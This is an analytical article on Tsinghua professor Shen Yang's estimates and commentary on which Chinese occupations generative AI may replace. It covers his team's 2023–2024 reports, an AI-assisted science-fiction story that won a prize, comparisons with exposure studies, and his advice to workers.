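# Shen Yang on generative AI and jobs in China

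## Who Shen Yang is, and his first work on AI and writing in 2023

Shen Yang (沈阳) is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies online media and artificial intelligence and often comments on both in the Chinese press. Since 2023 he has repeatedly discussed which occupations AI can take over, what people should learn in response, and how quickly the change will come. He has done so in reports issued with his team, in interviews and, less directly, through a short story he produced with AI and entered for a prize. His name is written with the same characters as the city of Shenyang, and other people share it, so a search for him returns many unrelated results.

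Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, writes answers one word at a time, each time estimating which word is likely to come next. Chinese writers usually use the term AIGC, short for "AI-generated content", for both the tools and what people make with them. Shen's team uses this term too.

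### A media and data scholar

Tsinghua University lists Shen as a professor in its schools of journalism and artificial intelligence. He directs the journalism school's Metaverse Culture Laboratory and New Media Research Center. He studies AI-generated content, new media, big data, online public opinion and the metaverse, the idea of shared three-dimensional virtual worlds. He has published more than 100 papers, leads a major state-funded project on internet governance, and designed a platform that processes over 100 million data entries a day.

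Shen's record makes him a credible source on what AI tools can do, and he has used them himself. His team has made more than 10,000 AI paintings and 1,000 pieces of music, and a short AI film with the state broadcaster CCTV. His record is not in labour economics and gives him no special authority on hiring or wages, so his figures on jobs are only as reliable as the method given for them.

The team also writes for a wide audience. Shen (2023), *AIGC发展研究* ("Research on the Development of AIGC"), lists reports going back to 2015 on virtual reality, 5G, virtual humans and the metaverse, and puts the readership of the metaverse reports at over ten million. The same pages describe a group of some twenty researchers that also guides two industry teams, one in AI and the metaverse and one in robots, and invites interested clients to get in touch. The laboratory's industrial sponsor is COL (中文在线),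 a digital publisher with 4.5 million registered authors. COL was already selling AI writing help on its fiction site 17K, and the heading of the slide on its AI products includes the words "replacing human labour". COL therefore has an interest in how people judge machine-written fiction, though this does not prove that the team's work on writers is biased.

### The May 2023 report on occupations

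The laboratory issued *AIGC发展研究* on 17 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. It is a slide deck of about 190 pages, mostly about technology, products and philosophy, with only a handful of slides on occupations. The title page credits both the team and "AIGC". The team explained that AI had generated more than 60% of the text, which people then revised, and that new ideas came mainly from humans. They did not mark whether the job tables came from humans or AI, so a reader cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot first proposed a given number.

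There is a method, at least in outline. Shen's team called it a task decomposition model: split an occupation into its tasks, estimate for each the probability that AI can take it over (its substitution probability), and combine the results. Six things are supposed to drive the estimates:

- how repetitive the task is
- how standardised it is
- how much originality and judgement it needs
- how far it depends on data
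- what it costs
- how complex the dealings with other people are

The worked example is a secretary. The team gave diary management 90%, documents 70%, administrative coordination 50% and unexpected problems 30%. It assumed each task takes up a quarter of the job, so the total is 0.25 × (90 + 70 + 50 + 30) = 60%.

That total depends heavily on the weights. A secretary who spends 40% of the day on the diary, 30% on documents, 20% on coordination and 10% on emergencies would have a total of 70%. Reversing those weights gives 50%. The team acknowledged that weighting the four tasks equally was an assumption, and it was not based on a time-use survey.

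The team also misread its result when it concluded that AI can replace 60% of a secretary's work, because the four inputs are probabilities, not shares of work. A 50% chance that AI takes over coordination doesn't mean that AI will do half of it. On either reading, the result is not a forecast that 60% of secretaries will lose their posts, since an employer might keep the same secretary and give them more work, or not replace the next one who leaves.

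Three tables then give overall rates for 46 entries. Each row names the basic tasks and the part that is hard to replace, followed by a single figure labelled 毛估, a rough estimate. A selection:

| Occupation | Rough estimate | Part the team judged hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Factory worker | 80% | Work needing manual skill and judgement |
| Programmer | 70% | Complex software development |
| Designer | 70% | Understanding and creating appealing designs |
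| Driver | 70% | Driving in complex surroundings |
| Accountant | 60% | Interpretation and financial advice |
| Journalist | 50% | Finding the story behind the news, in-depth interviews |
| Teacher | 50% | Complex student needs, personal care |
| Screenwriter | 40% | Complex relationships, human depth, cultural background |
| Lawyer | 35% | Applying legal principles, negotiation and litigation |
| Social worker | 20% | Understanding feelings, psychological support |
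| Massage therapist | 5% | Anatomy and the feel of muscle |

The team showed its calculation only for secretaries. For the other occupations, it gave no task scores, weights, data source or names of raters. Some rows are plainly jokes, such as the president of the United States at "0% or 100%" and internet trolls, which the team marked as not an occupation, at 70%. "Researcher" gets 30% and "scientist" 40%, with no reason given for the difference. The tables are best read as rankings based on the guesses of people who had used the tools a lot.

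The figures also combine the effects of language models and robots. A language model cannot harvest a field or fit a car door, so the 80% for factory workers and the 70% for farmers only make sense if robots are included. Yet on a slide about safe sectors, Shen's team counted physical labour among the "iron rice bowl" jobs, the Chinese phrase for secure employment, until robots become widespread. The team sorted industries on that slide by how much creativity and emotional contact they demand, and also classed highly creative and highly emotional work as safe.

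The section on risks is much more drastic. The team wrote that AIGC would fully replace programmers and graphic designers, and that illustrators, programmers and teachers would vanish as occupations, leaving a "useless class" whose physical, mental and emotional work has no value. But teachers are at 50% in the tables, and elsewhere in the deck the team noted that ChatGPT could not build complex software from end to end. The deck does not reconcile these conflicting statements, so the May 2023 report can be quoted to support almost any position on jobs.

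The team was more consistent about skills. It rated AIGC at 75 to 85 points out of 100 across all mental work, and argued that anyone who works with it can immediately raise a weak skill above 80. People who already exceed 80 in something may combine that strength with the skills AIGC gives them and get further ahead. If that is right, the people under pressure are those who sell competent but ordinary work. The team gave no source for these scores or for the percentages.

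The team then advised people to learn to instruct AI, keep learning, and combine fields. It listed new occupations such as AI trainer, AI ethics adviser and "AIGC novelist", who uses audience profiles to mass-produce web fiction. It gave most space to the prompt engineer, who writes instructions for a model, and cited salaries of up to $335,000 a year at some companies. It did not estimate how many of these jobs there would be, so the list doesn't show whether AI creates more jobs than it destroys. Shen's team returned to occupations in 2024 with a fuller estimate.

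### "Land of Machine Memories"

The three tables don't include novelists, but Shen's team covered them on other slides. On one, the team predicted that in web fiction AI would make experienced users faster, word count would no longer be a meaningful measure for the industry, and writers would face more complicated tests of quality. The team thought human imagination would still be necessary. Another slide gives steps for writing science fiction: have the AI propose a theme, write the opening and the ending, build scenes and characters in between, then polish the details.

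Later that year Shen publicly tried a method very close to this one. The fullest account is China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come as science fiction award won by*, from January 2024. His story, "Land of Machine Memories" (机忆之地), follows Li Xiao, a neural engineer who loses all memory of her family in a failed experiment and sets out to recover it with an AI friend called Neura. Shen used AI to generate the title, text, illustrations and pen name, QuartZen.

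Shen used 66 rounds of prompts over about three hours. The program could handle only a limited length of text at a time, so he first had it produce an outline, then added detail to it, settled the ideas paragraph by paragraph and put the pieces together. The draft was 43,061 characters long, and the finished story was 5,915.

He told China Daily that he was surprised to get "a complete story outline in seconds" from a few keywords. The program could also be "stupid". When he asked it to rewrite a paragraph in the style of Franz Kafka, it wrote that the heroine stood there like a character in Kafka's works.

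The ending impressed him most. In it, Neura tells Li that emotions are a response to emptiness and can never be satisfied. Shen took this as "emergence", meaning knowledge or behaviour beyond human regulation. His colleague Chen Huimin, a computer scientist by training, gave the paper the usual technical definition: a sudden change in what a model can do once it reaches a certain size. One striking passage is poor evidence of emergence in either sense, especially since Shen had asked for the ending again and again and chose when to stop.

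The contest was the fifth youth popular science and science fiction competition of the Jiangsu Popular Science Writers Association. It is mainly for beginners aged 14 to 45, and college students are the most important group of entrants. Fu Changyi, who heads the association's science fiction committee, knew of Shen's work with AI and invited him to enter. The rules did not ban AI, according to Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition*. Fu did not tell the judges about the story's origin, and he told China Daily that "it was a bit like an experiment."

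Three of the six judges recommended the story, which was enough for a second prize; a special prize required five recommendations. Only one judge realised that AI had written it. Wang Yanzhong, a science fiction novelist, did not notice at first and praised its density of knowledge. "Compared with the works of beginners, it's outstanding," he said. Suo Hefu, also a novelist, found the writing weak and the plot disjointed. He still gave it 72 points, and said half-jokingly that he had given some of the human entries only 27.

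Shen's entry was one of 18 works that won second prize, out of nearly 200 entries. Six special prizes and 14 first prizes ranked above it. In Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?* (2023), the linguist Mark Liberman calculated that about one entry in five had done as well or better. He also divided the draft's length by the number of prompts, got roughly 600 characters per prompt, and concluded that the system had needed a lot of help.

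Readers of the blog found the text online, along with earlier drafts and many of the prompts, and criticized it. One called the prose "naff" and compared it to pulp fiction in stiff translation, though he saw no sign that a machine had written it. Another was amused that the heroine wakes up in a hospital bed, since Shen had repeatedly demanded something shocking and never seen before.

Shen planned to detail his creation process so that anyone could "create good fiction with AI", according to the headline of *Journalism professor Shen Yang plans to detail his creation process so anyone* (2023), a South China Morning Post article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The line beneath the headline reports fears of "irreversible damage" to literature. If anyone can produce passable fiction in an afternoon, more people will be able to write it, and people who write it for a living will face more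 competition.

The story is only one case, but it shows that by 2023 a practised user could spend three hours with a language model and get a short piece that half of a panel unaware of its origin would recommend in a beginners' contest. The draft was produced at more than 14,000 characters an hour. Chinese web-fiction sites often pay by the character, and where they do, that speed threatens the rate of pay well before machines can write great fiction. The May report had pointed to this mechanism in its remark about word count, and it is a more serious argument about writers' jobs than the prize.

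The trial did not replace the writer's whole job, however. In the terms of the secretary example, AI did most of the drafting, while Shen still did the planning, rejecting and cutting. It was also a single entry by a man who had worked with such tools for years, and the organiser who invited it knew it was an AI story. Nobody gave a student the same program and three hours for comparison. The result also doesn't show whether writers will lose work, because that depends on what publishers commission and what readers pay for, and this was a contest for beginners whose judges were not buying the stories.

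Some of that testing has since moved to the book trade. In 2026 ArtsHub's *AI might have just won a literary prize* discussed a newer suspected case and quoted James Daunt, chief executive of the American bookseller Barnes & Noble, who said he would be comfortable stocking AI-written books if they were clearly labelled, though he doubted there was much of a market for them. ArtsHub noted that Amazon already lists thousands of AI-written books.

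## The 2024 estimate of which occupations AI can replace

In July 2024 He Jing, an assistant professor at Beihang University in Beijing who works on AI and big data, and Shen published a paper on AIGC and careers that used the team's method. The eight-page, peer-reviewed paper appeared in 图书情报知识 (*Documentation, Information and Knowledge*), a Chinese journal of library and information science, with Shen as corresponding author. It is his most systematic statement on which occupations AI can replace.

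### Three steps and three classes

The model follows the same three steps as the May 2023 slides: split an occupation into tasks, estimate each task's substitution probability, and combine the results. The paper's abstract gives no formula, data source, raters or scores, so it doesn't show which occupations came out highest or lowest. The nearest thing to a formula is the secretary calculation in the slides, which in general form is:

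S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here *w* is a task's share of the job, *p* is its substitution probability, and the shares add up to 1. He Jing and Shen may have used a more elaborate formula in the paper.

The 2023 tables included manual work, but the abstract presents the model as a way to study the replacement of mental work, which better suits a paper about generative AI.

He Jing and Shen then sorted occupations into three classes: traditional occupations that AI can replace, occupations that complement AI and develop alongside it, and new occupations with high potential. The abstract doesn't list any occupations in these classes. AI trainers and prompt engineers, which the team had promoted as new jobs in 2023, seem to belong in the third class, but this is a guess.

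A substitution rate alone can't produce these classes. It can rank existing occupations, but a low rate may mean either that AI makes the worker much more productive or that AI has almost nothing to offer. The team gave massage therapists 5%, for example, but that doesn't show that they work in partnership with AI. New occupations are even harder to classify this way, because a job that barely exists has no settled list of tasks to score. He Jing and Shen must therefore have used some further judgement to fill the second and third classes.

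They advise workers to understand how machines reason, broaden their basic AI skills, and build on their own strengths when working with AI. This is sensible but general, and the abstract doesn't vary the advice by class. An accountant in a shrinking occupation may need retraining, for example, while a nurse in a complementary one may need better software.

### What a score of 0.67 means

A small example shows what the formula can and cannot tell a worker. The numbers are invented and do not come from He Jing and Shen. Suppose an office worker spends half her time drafting routine documents, 30% checking figures and 20% calming angry customers. Suppose also that the probabilities of AI being able to take over these tasks are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Then:

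(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67

On average across the possible outcomes, AI could do tasks that fill 67% of her time. The chance that it could do her whole job is much lower, about 11% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2) if the three outcomes are independent. Even if they are linked, the chance can't exceed 20%, the probability for the hardest task.

The formula has no time variable, so a score of 0.67 could describe next year or 2040. To forecast a date, He Jing and Shen would also need to estimate how each probability rises from year to year and how long employers take to buy the software and reorganise the work around it.

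The score is also not a layoff rate. If AI took over 67% of the hours of 100 such workers, their employer could produce the same output with 33. If staff had to spend a third of the freed hours checking the AI's work, the employer would need about 55. If lower prices tripled orders and no checking was needed, it would need 99. A score of 0.67 is compatible with all three outcomes and gives no reason to expect one over the others.

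An employer may care more about what each task is worth than how long it takes. If calming customers takes a fifth of the week but accounts for 60% of the worker's value, and the other two tasks account for 20% each, weighting by value lowers the score to 0.42. Adding up tasks also assumes that they can be separated. The worker may be good with angry customers because she drafted the documents they are angry about. If AI takes over the drafting, she may get worse at calming customers, even though that task was supposed to be safe from AI.

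### The reports of September and November 2024

In September, two months after the paper, Shen and his team issued a new edition of their slide deck. They reprinted the secretary example and the 46 rough estimates unchanged, again without saying whether people or AI had produced them.

The rates did not change in sixteen months, which is odd because the team's opinion of AI had risen a good deal. A first-person slide, presumably in Shen's voice, ranks OpenAI's new reasoning model o1 between an assistant and an associate professor in humanities and social science research. The team also claimed that AI had in effect passed the Turing test, meaning that people can't tell its output from a human's, in text, images, music, video and driving. It described an AI-written academic paper of 8,264 characters that took about half an hour, with 15 exchanges and ten minutes of layout and cutting. Yet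 the rate for researchers stayed at 30% and the rate for drivers at 70%. The 2023 figures may have already allowed for this progress, or nobody may have revised them. The team did not explain, and a reader can't tell because the rates have no dates attached.

The September deck has more useful numbers among the team's showcase projects. For a poster for the China International Import Expo, the team recorded one worker and two days, each marked "-50%". A short animated video for the news agency Xinhua took one worker, also marked "-50%", and two hours, marked "-80%". If these are cuts against ordinary production, the poster took 75% less labour and the video 90% less, because fewer people worked for less time.

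A chart for the team's clothing-design platform comes even closer to a real breakdown of work into tasks. It divides garment-making into six stages and lists claimed savings of 50% on creative experiments, 50% on design planning, and 80% on drawing and pattern artwork. It lists none for preparing materials, adjusting the cut or sewing samples.

These figures come from a team that was advertising its own work and did not describe the baseline, and the projects were presumably among its best. But the figures measure hours spent on a named job, which the 46 rough estimates do not. Similar records of hours for a few hundred ordinary commissions would be a far better basis for the 70% estimate for designers, though they would not show whether clients order more posters once each one is cheap.

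In November, Shen and his team replaced the percentages with a grid that rates occupations by how far AI can replace the work and how much people gain from working with AI. The team's listed members now included He Jing.

| | Little to gain from working with AI | Much to gain from working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to replace** | Highly individual or artistic work, where AI adds little | AI can't take over fully but clearly improves speed, quality or innovation |
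| **Easy to replace** | AI can do all or most of the work | AI can do many of the tasks, and people who work with it perform better still |

This grid improves on both the tables and the three classes. Its second scale separates the massage therapist, whom AI can neither replace nor help much, from the professional whom it makes more productive. The three classes had no obvious place for the therapist. But the grid has no box for new occupations, and the team did not place any existing ones in it. The box for work that is easy to replace but also gains from collaboration is the hardest to interpret. A programmer could well belong there, and a company could respond by writing much more software or by employing far fewer programmers.

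The team was also gloomier about society as a whole in the November deck. In a table of historical stages, it wrote that most people support a few in farming societies, most people support most people in industrial societies, and a few will support the many in an "AI society". It labelled these two groups "technical elite" and "ordinary people". On another slide, it wrote that smarter production currently comes with fewer job opportunities. These claims concern who earns an income and who lives on someone else's, which a substitution rate doesn't measure, and the team offered no employment data for them. The same table lists designers among the main occupations of the AI society, two months after the team had rated them 70% replaceable. Both can be true if fewer designers do much more work, but the team would have to argue for that.

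### A comparison with scores for 1,606 Chinese occupations

Other researchers have scored Chinese occupations using a method that outsiders can inspect. *Large language models at work in China's labor market* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in 2023, covers 1,606 entries in the official Chinese dictionary of occupations, excluding political leaders, soldiers and a residual group. The researchers gave each description to OpenAI's GPT-4 and two Chinese models, GLM and InternLM, and asked whether a worker with a tool like ChatGPT could do the job in half the time at the same quality. A clear yes counted as 1, either of two intermediate answers as 0.5 and a no as 0. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, each model scored every occupation eight times and the researchers averaged the results.

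The result, called exposure, measures how much of an occupation AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone loses a job. Exposure is a more modest measure than a probability of replacement and is easier to defend, because a task that AI speeds up may still require a person.

| | Shen's team, September 2024 | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 46, some of them jokes | 1,606 |
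| Question | Can AI take the work over? | Can a language model halve the time? |
| Raters | Not named | Three language models, checked against human experts |
| High scores | Factory workers, programmers, drivers, designers | Teachers, finance professionals, press and culture professionals |
| Low scores | Massage therapists, social workers | Manufacturing, farming, mining and construction, as industries |

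The two lists disagree most about manual work. Shen's team put factory workers at the top, while Chen and colleagues found low exposure in manufacturing. Much of this difference arises because the team's rates seem to include robots, and Chen and colleagues considered only language models. The disagreement about teachers is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues found them among the most exposed occupations, but Shen's team put them in the middle of its table, at 50%. The student needs and personal care that the team cited are reasons to doubt that AI will replace teachers, but AI could still halve the time they spend on preparation and marking.

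Chen and colleagues also found more exposure in occupations with higher pay, and in those where pay rises more with experience. The effects were strongest on analytical work that follows no fixed routine. This fits poorly with the team's method, which counts repetition and standardisation among the six things that make a task replaceable. Those two criteria suited older software, which followed steps a programmer could spell out, but a language model can draft a legal argument or a lesson plan without anyone having written down the rules.

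To explain the difference, Chen and colleagues built a theoretical model that orders tasks from the simplest, at 0, to the most complex, at 1. For older AI they set productivity on task *i* at (1 − *i*)^μ, where μ is a positive number, so productivity falls to zero at the most complex task. They assumed this curve, which suits their argument, and did not measure it. They attribute the different pattern for language models to scaling laws, the regular gains that such models make with more data and computing power.

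However, *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化* ("Generative AI and the Divergence of Firms' Labour Demand"), a study of Chinese job advertisements from 2022 and 2023, found that hiring fell more in routine occupations than in others.

He Jing and Shen's model starts from tasks, which should make it more accurate than scoring whole occupations, provided that someone supplies the tasks. Chen and colleagues had to score whole occupations because the Chinese dictionary describes each occupation's work but doesn't break it into separate tasks. Peking University's National School of Development (北京大学国家发展研究院), working with the recruitment company Zhaopin, used separate tasks in *中国“人工智能-大语言模型技术”暴露指数构建方法与数据说明* (2025). It combined task lists from O*NET, a database of American occupations, with Chinese job advertisements. An electrician's tasks, for example, include following blueprints to place the wiring and giving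 customers a rough cost estimate. The school published the procedure so that other researchers could trace and repeat it. However, the lists are American, and the same job title can cover different work in China.

### When the raters disagree

All of these methods depend on someone's judgement of what AI can do, and evidence from 2026 suggests that this judgement is less stable than the scores imply. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, a working paper published in April by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading AI models the same tasks and scoring rules. The highest average exposure score among the models was 3.6 times the lowest. In some comparisons, the models agreed on only 57% of ratings.

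Xinhua (新华社), in *AI会取代哪些职业?* (2026), reported the result to Chinese readers and named the models as ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models disagreed about accountants, advertising managers and chief executives. ChatGPT and Gemini agreed more often, but still differed about a quarter of the time. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini rated them much lower. Shen's team gave a single figure of 60% for accountants, with no range.

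The researchers offered one reason beyond differences between the models. Financial analysts adopted AI early, and text produced through their use of it was later used to train new models. A model may therefore rate an occupation as exposed partly because its training data includes so much of that occupation's work with AI, in which case the score would partly reflect how early the occupation adopted the tools.

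The disagreement also changes what economists conclude about jobs. Yin and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis with each model's scores, keeping the employment data the same. The analysis compares employment in more and less exposed groups before and after a change. For individual workers, the estimated effect was up to 2.4 times as large with one model's scores as with another's. For American counties, the estimate was a statistically significant fall with one set of scores and an insignificant rise with another.

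Chen and colleagues had found the same problem earlier. The average score for Chinese occupations was 0.44 from GLM, 0.24 from GPT-4 and 0.18 from InternLM. The correlations between the models' scores for single occupations were weak, between 0.19 and 0.29, where 1 would mean that they move exactly together. Scoring each occupation eight times evens out the variation in one model's scores, but not the differences between models. Agreement was better for 63 broad groups of occupations, where the combined scores had a correlation of 0.65 with those of human experts in economics and AI. That is close enough to support the claim that teachers are more exposed than miners, but not a precise figure for a single job.

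The problem remains when researchers use human ratings or records of actual AI use. Human ratings are subjective, as Xinhua noted, and usage records usually come from a single AI company. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that such records reflect who a platform's customers are as well as what AI can do. Changing only the platform altered the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9, and consumer and business records from the same company produced estimates in opposite directions.

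People may act on these numbers. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor article by one of the NBER researchers, describes a worker who reads that her occupation is "highly exposed" and concludes that her job is in danger, and an official who uses the same score to decide where to spend scarce training money. Shen's percentages are even more likely to be used this way because they are labelled "replacement". The NBER researchers recommend using several models, treating their answers with caution, and surveying how people actually use AI at work and for which tasks. He Jing and Shen could do all of this within their three steps, giving each task a range instead of a single probability. The scores would still need to be checked against what happens to jobs. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*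 points out that researchers can't yet do this, so nobody knows which of the current scores are right.

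## His advice to students and workers, and the pace he expected, 2024 to 2026

A replacement score does little to help a student decide what to learn. Shen has given advice on this mainly through his teaching and in interviews. Journalists often paraphrase him in those interviews, so it matters which words are his own.

### Homework with AI

In the autumn term of 2023, Shen taught a Tsinghua elective on the metaverse. For the final assignment, he had students use AI tools and knowledge from several disciplines to solve a problem of their choice. China Youth Daily (2024) reported the results in *清华一场教学实验拷问人机互动边界* ("A Tsinghua Teaching Experiment Probes the Limits of Human–Machine Interaction"), which the news site Huanqiu republished. Huanqiu's copy is timestamped 26 February 2024, eleven days after OpenAI announced its video generator Sora.

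Critics of such homework fear that students will lose abilities they would otherwise have trained. Shen leaned towards those who want students to master the tools early. In the newspaper's paraphrase, he wants students to treat the AI's answer as a "new starting point", then think further, improve it and create something new. To do that, they must be able to ask questions, know what the model can't do, and be better than the model.

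The last condition is demanding. Xie Zhiqing, an architecture undergraduate, asked a model how to build on Mars and got a proposal for a circular city of spherical, modular buildings that could cope with thin air, radiation and dust storms. Xie then fed keywords from the answer to an image generator. An architecture student has some basis for judging such a proposal, but someone from another field would mostly have to trust the answer. The article also includes no comparison with students who worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the class learned more this way.

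Shen also thinks people should use AI for things they could not do before, such as building houses on Mars, curing cancer and generating power from nuclear fusion. Few people will ever work on these problems, but the remark fits an idea he developed in 2026, that the gains from AI come from new kinds of work as well as from doing existing work with fewer people.

In the same article, Shen called ChatGPT the first major turning point for AIGC, because it made text models practical, and Sora the second, because it brought text-to-video to an early maturity. They were less than fifteen months apart, and this pace surprised him. He thought it might mean that existing algorithms and computing power could still produce many new changes. But Sora had only been announced at that point, and Shen's laboratory still listed it as closed to the public that autumn, so the second turning point came well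 before employers could use the product.

### The laboratory's slides

Interviews from 2025 in which Shen discusses jobs are hard to find, but a slide deck from his laboratory circulated that year, Yin Jian's *AIGC如何助力工作和学习* ("How AIGC Can Help with Work and Study"). One copy has a download stamp of 14 February 2025, and the newest products in it date from October 2024, so Yin probably prepared it in late 2024. Because Yin was the presenter, the advice shouldn't be quoted as Shen's own words.

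Much of the advice is practical. Yin suggested treating a chatbot like a contractor and sending the work back with requests to expand thin parts, use simpler language, cut the text to 1,000 characters, or add data and examples. Other slides cover reading long documents, building spreadsheets by chat and making presentations.

On jobs, Yin reused the secretary example and some of the rough estimates from 2023. In one slide, Yin presented AI replacing people as already a reality. As evidence, Yin cited the marketing company BlueFocus, which had stopped outsourcing its copywriting, and a forecast by Lin Fan, chief executive of the career network Maimai. Lin thought AI might replace people in repetitive basic work within two to three years, and that white-collar workers might lose their jobs before blue-collar ones. Later in the deck, Yin told the audience not to be too anxious, since professional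 skill combined with AI can greatly increase what one person can do.

However, learning the tools does not seem to make people less anxious. In *AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器* ("As AI Enters the Workplace, the Real Challenge May Not Be Machines"), Zhuang Jiachi (2026) of the Central University of Finance and Economics discusses a Tencent and Fudan University survey of 6,691 people. Of the respondents, 62.0% worried about losing out to people who use AI better, and 54.3% felt uneasy about AI's ability to do the core of their job. Skilled users scored 71.3 on an anxiety index, against 60.5 for beginners, but they were also more confident of adapting (84.8 against 64.5). The survey doesn't establish whether the skill or the anxiety came first, and people in threatened jobs may learn AI because they are already worried.

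Yin presented a four-step model called "four abilities education" (四能教育). In the first step, AI tailors teaching to raise a learner from low to high ability. In the second, it brings in other fields so that the learner gains several skills. The third step is deep study and critical thinking, which are supposed to make these abilities exceptional. The fourth uses new ways of thinking to reach 异能, a word that often means supernatural powers. A school could test the first two steps with ordinary exams, but Yin gave no measure for the fourth.

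### Demand upgrading

Shen's fullest statement on work is an interview that Cui Wei (2026) published in China City News (中国城市报) on 30 March 2026, under the headline *AI革命加速人类价值全面迁移* ("The AI Revolution Speeds Up the Migration of Human Value"). Cui began with junior programmers in Wuhan whose workload had fallen sharply, assistant lawyers in Shanghai who clear piles of files with the chatbot Doubao, and AI presenters in Hangzhou who sell goods around the clock. Shen answered with the idea of demand upgrading (需求升阶). It has five steps:

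1. Machines take over the tasks that can be standardised.
2. What those tasks produce becomes cheap and plentiful, which ends what Shen calls scarcity in production.
3. Demand moves up. People who can get standard things cheaply start to want other things.
4. Employers redesign jobs around the new demand. Shen's word is "recompiled", as a programmer would say of code.
5. The value of human work shifts from carrying out tasks to responsibility, relationships, judgement, care and creation.

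Shen's direct quotations briefly cover all of these steps, including his claim that employment "will not end" because of automation. The third step matters most for jobs, and the number it creates depends on how much of the savings goes into wages and how much each new job pays. In an example with invented numbers, a city's businesses pay ten designers 100,000 yuan a year each, or one million yuan in total. If two designers can do the same work with 100,000 yuan of AI software, the total falls to 300,000 yuan and the businesses save 700,000. If all of the savings go into the wages of carers, tutors and other service workers at 100,000 yuan each, they fund seven jobs, while eight designers have lost theirs. At 70,000 yuan each, they fund ten. The city then has more jobs than before, but the new ones pay 30% less.

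The example leaves out jobs at the software company, and it assumes that prices fall. If the design agency keeps charging one million yuan, the 700,000 goes to its owner, and new jobs depend on what the owner buys. Shen addressed this only briefly, saying that the gains will gradually spread through price competition, the diffusion of technology, open-source software and public policy. The first three mainly make things cheaper, which is not much help to someone who has lost a wage. Public policy could replace the wage, but he named no measure.

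Machines may also meet some of the new demand. Yin's slides list emotional understanding among AI's strengths and suggest that people with nobody to confide in talk to a chatbot. If enough people are satisfied with that, demand for company and comfort will grow without creating as many jobs for counsellors.

The strongest claim in the interview is Cui's paraphrase that Shen firmly believes technological revolutions always create jobs on balance. In the narrower quotation that follows, Shen recalled how farming, industry and the internet changed work, and said that AI will also destroy old jobs but that more new ones will appear. This comes close to saying that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, but Shen gave no number or period.

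### The work he expects to keep its value

Cui also paraphrased Shen's list of work that will remain valuable, with a reason for each kind:

- **Nursing and mental health care:** empathy and humane care
- **Teaching and mentoring:** adapting to each student and shaping character
- **Skilled crafts and on-site services:** dealing with the unexpected, and skilled hands
- **High-end creative art:** aesthetic judgement and original expression
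- **Leadership and ethical decisions:** taking responsibility and choosing between values
- **Personalised experience services:** warmth and individual attention

Responsibility is the most durable of these reasons because it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. A hospital may want a named doctor to answer for a diagnosis even if the software is usually right. But one person can answer for a lot of work. If a senior accountant signs off work that ten juniors used to prepare, the need for a signature protects only the senior accountant's job.

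Shen's reason for needing teachers is weaker. He first says they are needed to adapt their teaching to each student (因材施教), but later uses the same phrase for something AI will help them do. Shaping character is therefore the more distinctively human part of their work. His case for craft workers also needs narrowing, because elsewhere in the interview he expects AI and robots to take over physical labour. He presumably means work that differs each time, such as repairs in an old flat, rather than assembly on a production line.

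The term "high-end" excludes most commercial illustrators, including Cui's own example, Wang Wenjun. Wang said that AI had removed much of the routine design work and left time for a nail-art business, which now earns almost as much as the main job. This fits demand upgrading well, because nail art is a personal service done by hand. Wang was pleased with the arrangement but still had the salary from the main job, and an illustrator who had lost that salary might describe the same move differently.

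### Who can follow the advice

Shen's four pieces of advice in the interview are direct quotations, and they are more specific than the advice in his 2024 paper with He Jing. The first is to become skilled with AI tools and move from carrying out tasks to supervising and improving AI systems. Experienced employees are best placed to do this because they already know what good work looks like. However, Zhuang points out that using AI well takes access to tools, time to learn, an employer's permission and room to make mistakes, and that people without steady employment often have to fit study around jobs and caring for their families.

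Shen returned to supervision in October 2026, in an interview with the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元, 2026), *人类最后只剩签字权？* ("Will Humans Be Left with Only the Right to Sign?"). He argued that the easier it becomes to generate something, the more important it is to check it. In software, he said, people are moving from repetitive coding to setting goals, judging value and controlling risk. In mathematics, he expects human checking to become scarcer than new results. This could benefit people who can check, although machines will do some of the supervising too. His verification scheme has four stages, starting with AI, followed by people, society, and finally time and natural laws.

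Newcomers have a harder problem, because people usually learn to judge work by doing simpler tasks first. Gu Wenjian (2026), an editor at the business outlet Yicai, warns in *AI越强，越要为年轻人守住职业起点* ("The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Must Protect Young People's Career Starting Point") that young people who can't get a first job may lack the experience to enter new occupations later. Yang Bin, a management professor at Tsinghua, wants society to fund and design entry-level jobs where beginners can be clumsy and learn from their mistakes. He told Caixin (2026), in *AI时代初级岗位塌陷* ("The Collapse of Entry-Level Jobs in the AI Era"), that internships were already getting harder to find before AI, partly because companies worried about confidentiality and continuity.

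Shen was more hopeful about the young in October. He said that AI favours experienced scholars with good judgement and young people willing to explore, and weakens only the barriers based on seniority. He was talking about mathematics, where a student can show her ability by proving a theorem, and not about fields like accounting, where a trainee still needs someone to hire her.

His second piece of advice is to enter growing fields. He named AI maintenance, robot deployment, green energy and biotechnology, but gave no vacancy figures. Cui's other article on the same newspaper page, about drone light show planners, illustrates what such a move may require. The government recognised the occupation in July 2025. A fifteen-minute show takes more than a week to program, and planners have to understand flying, design, code and site management. Established planners start at about 10,000 yuan a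 month. A young engineer could reasonably train for this, but it would be much harder for a fifty-year-old clerk.

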